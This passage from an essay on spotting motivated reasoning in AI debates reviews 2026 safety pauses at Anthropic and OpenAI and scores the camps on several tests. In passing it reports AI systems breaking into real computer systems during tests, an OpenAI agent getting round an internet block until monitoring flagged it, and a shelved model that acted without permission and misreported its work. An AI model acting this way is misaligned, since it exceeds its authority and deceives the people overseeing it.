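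Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think that admitting a constraint was better than retaining a promise nobody would follow. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. The 2023 pledge had required little of the company until it came close to applying, so it was never strong evidence of sincerity.

### Pauses in training

Anthropic did pause some work later that year, after its models got into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. By the end of August, most of that training had resumed, but some was still waiting for a manual review.

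Nolan (2026) called Anthropic the second leading laboratory to reveal such a pause, after OpenAI's two-week pause in some of its training. OpenAI also kept many projects involving its Astra models on hold until they met stricter security rules. In September, an OpenAI agent in training got round a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company ended the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, testing and tool use for its most powerful models until it had better safeguards.

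In February Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would pause or slow down by a significant amount because of a voluntary safety policy. Six months later OpenAI was holding back Astra work because the models might have reached "critical" cyber capability, a level defined in OpenAI's own safety policy. His forecast was too pessimistic, at least about partial pauses, although he could argue that this pause was not "significant".

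These pauses also had commercial benefits. A company whose models have just broken into other people's systems could lose customers or face lawsuits if it carried on as before. Better training makes better products. Anthropic had frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month in April, and it found problems in more than 10% of the tasks, including some that were broken. Both leading companies stopped some work at around the same time, which limited how much ground either could lose to the other. The published accounts don't give the cost of any of the pauses, so *c* is unknown.

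Another decision Anthropic made in April is better evidence. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* dates this to around the time Anthropic said it would not release its Mythos model to the public. The move came before the July incidents, so it was not a reaction to public anger about them. But Anthropic also had a business reason to protect its most valuable model from theft.

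In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic wrote that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It used this failure to argue for coordinated pacing, which it already wanted, but the admission also gave customers a reason to doubt its other safety checks.

### A model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without human help, but worse than GPT-6 Astra at telling users honestly what it had and hadn't done. It also reports that the model acted without permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe.

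Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in the new model. It was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult, but it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The decision to shelve the model was announced a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where a new model would have been useful publicity.

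On a commercial reading, OpenAI declined to sell a defective product, since few businesses want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. Skipping the model was also closer to a delay than a sacrifice, because OpenAI had other models to sell and was releasing new ones quickly. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before. Israel National News, in *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, adds that further models were due soon.

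OpenAI still gave up its most capable product at an awkward moment, even though it could have released the model with a warning. This is modest evidence that it takes safety seriously when selling to customers. It is weaker evidence that it does so in its own laboratory, because Jain's "extremely high bar" applied to models that reach users, and the Hugging Face attack began in an internal test.

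Sacrifices can mislead in other ways too. They show conviction, but they don't show that someone is right. Rich companies also have more to give up than campaigners do. CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that signals can be noisy and confuse some audiences. The two AI company employees who publicly supported a ban on superintelligence risked their jobs and careers, which is more than any executive personally gave up in these three episodes, but they could still be wrong about the danger.

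### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord designed their test to detect *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for things as they are. They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Among those with reliable service, 60.2% wanted to keep it and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service the other group had. Among those with unreliable service, 58.3% wanted to keep it and 5.8% preferred the more reliable service.

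When someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, the test is to ask whether it would be good to reduce it. If they think both changes would be bad, they have to explain why the present value is better than those just above and below it. Few possible values are better than their neighbors on both sides, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them. Bostrom and Ord's example is human intelligence. Many people oppose raising it by genetic means, but almost nobody would want to lower it.

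A person can have a good reason to keep an existing standard. Bostrom and Ord accept that America might keep its old units of measurement because switching to metric would cost too much. The EU could similarly defend its threshold of 10²⁵ operations on the grounds that companies have made plans around it.

A second version of the test deals with such transition costs. Bostrom and Ord imagine that a poison in the water supply damages everyone's brains, and that a safe gene therapy exactly makes up for the damage. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which would leave people more intelligent than before. Nobody would add new poison to prevent that, so the objection can't have been to higher intelligence itself. A similar case for AI would be an earthquake that closes the main chip factories and halves the pace of progress for two years. By the time the factories reopen, the contracts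 have been broken and the staff have moved on. An accelerationist who opposed a slowdown only because of such disruption should not object to keeping the slower pace.

Most AI camps want to change something, so the original test rarely identifies motivated framing among them. The test is more useful if we keep the policy fixed, reverse the framing, and ask whether the speaker would still want the policy if the opposite description of AI were true. If so, the framing isn't the reason for the policy. Either the policy works under both descriptions, or the speaker has another reason and should give it.

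Accelerationists say that nobody can foresee AI's effects and Trump says that he can, yet both oppose strict regulation. Thierer passes the adapted test because he openly gives another reason for his position, the freedom to experiment. Sanders wanted to stop new data centres months before he could cite the Hugging Face attack, but he too gave a separate reason, protecting workers. The British government does worse on the test because its description of AI became much more alarming during 2026, while its promises still placed no duty on developers.

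People sometimes have good reasons to support the same policy when the framing is reversed. Narayanan and Kapoor have explained why a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027* is hard to find. Yet they and the *AI 2027* team wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* together for Asterisk. The article supports transparency from developers, independent audits, and governments able to track AI. It opposes unmonitored self-improvement and letting AI control critical systems on its own. People who support these measures don't need to choose a convenient framing, because the measures make sense under either.

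People can easily answer a hypothetical question dishonestly, and even an honest person may not know the answer, so it is better to look for cases in which someone's framing did change. Bostrom and Ord note that their test is less decisive for very large changes, and going from a steady trend to an unforeseeable catastrophe is one.

### Why the results don't multiply

In the earlier example, a change of framing tripled the odds that a speaker was motivated. If a speaker failed three independent tests of that strength, the odds would rise to 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%, but the tests are seldom independent.

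Anthropic's removal of its pledge was a single decision, but it can count as three failures: avoiding a burden, abandoning a condition named in advance, and telling the public something different from before. If the second and third failures were bound to follow from the first, whether or not the company was honest, they would add no evidence, and the figure would stay at 75%.

Most cases fall in between. Suppose that, among speakers who have failed one test, 90% of the motivated ones and 75% of the honest ones also fail another. The second failure then multiplies the odds that a speaker is motivated by only 0.9/0.75, or 1.2, raising them from 3 to 1 to 3.6 to 1, a probability of about 78%.

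Using many tests also makes it easier to find a failure somewhere. If an honest speaker has a 20% chance of failing each of seven independent tests, the chance of failing at least one is

1 − 0.8⁷ ≈ 79%

A critic who runs all seven tests on an opponent and reports only the worst result can make most honest people look suspicious. A fair critic chooses the tests beforehand and applies the same ones to their own side.

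### What a motive proves

A claim may be true even if the speaker is certainly motivated. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that AI research is about to speed up sharply, and a company that would profit from that belief announces that the speedup is coming. If the company would have said so whether or not it was true, the announcement isn't evidence either way, and the reader should stay at 30%. Lowering the estimate to 10% would wrongly treat the company's interest in the claim as evidence against it.

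The reader should then look for evidence that doesn't depend on the company's word, such as METR's measurements or OpenAI's figures on real research tasks. The same rule applies to reassurance. Anyone who ignores Anthropic's warnings because it could profit from regulation should also ignore Andreessen's optimism, because he invests in technology companies.

A change of position is harder to judge when the speaker cites new evidence that also suits their interests. The order of events helps, because evidence that arrived after the change can't have caused it. It also helps to ask whether people with the opposite interest accept the evidence, and whether the speaker accepts its inconvenient consequences.

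Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pledge differ on these points. It had learned since 2023 that its thresholds were ambiguous, and outsiders could recognise the problem. But ambiguity doesn't by itself favour a weaker promise, since a more cautious company could have decided to pause whenever it couldn't rule out danger. The political climate was not new evidence, since Karnofsky himself says the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. Anthropic could cite outside support for its claim that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone, because the research organisation RAND had called the highest level of security "currently not possible" in a report.

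That last reason implied an inconvenient obligation, because a company that can't make AI safe alone should want rules for all AI companies. Williams and Freund complained that Anthropic was doing less to get such rules than its own reasoning required. Amodei's proposals from June onwards went much further towards them, which makes the February explanation more believable than it was at the time. However, rules that bind every competitor can also suit a market leader.

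### The camps against the tests

In the grid below, "AI developers" means OpenAI and Anthropic. A blank cell means there is too little evidence to judge, not that the camp passes. Several cells in a column may reflect the same decision, so adding them up would not give a fair score.

| Test | AI developers | "Normal technology" authors | Pause advocates | Accelerationists | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
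| One standard for harms and benefits | | Mixed: ask for firm evidence of catastrophe, but less that waiting is safe | Mixed: say little about what a ban would cost | Fail: treat only the risks as speculative | |
| Same claim to every audience | Mixed: Altman was vaguer about danger in the Senate | | | | |
| Stated object of prediction | Mixed: precise about scaling, vague about its value | Pass: separate capabilities from social effects | Mixed: clear about the outcome, but not about which systems would cause it | Fail: Trump spoke only of "things that won't happen" | Mixed: precise in California, vague in Britain |
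| Conditions for changing one's mind | Mixed: Anthropic named thresholds, then changed what they required | Mixed: one dated condition and one undefined exception | Fail: name no result that would change their forecast | Mixed: Thierer makes an exception for catastrophic harm | Mixed: EU law says when to update its threshold, but the Commission was slow to act |
| Forecasts that can be scored | Pass: gave periods for AGI and biological risk | Pass: made testable claims about forecasting and persuasion | Fail: give no date | Fail: Andreessen predicts growth towards "infinity" | |
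| Acceptance of costs | Mixed: partial pauses and a shelved model, but also a dropped pledge | | Pass: some AI company employees support a ban | | |
| Reversal test | Mixed: Amodei's policy changed with his framing, but Altman's changed without it | Mixed: resilience suits both framings, but the camp formed while opposing a bill | Mixed: Sanders wanted a halt before the attack, but gave another reason | Mixed: Thierer gives another reason, but Trump relies on his forecast | Fail in Britain: the framing changed much more than the policy |
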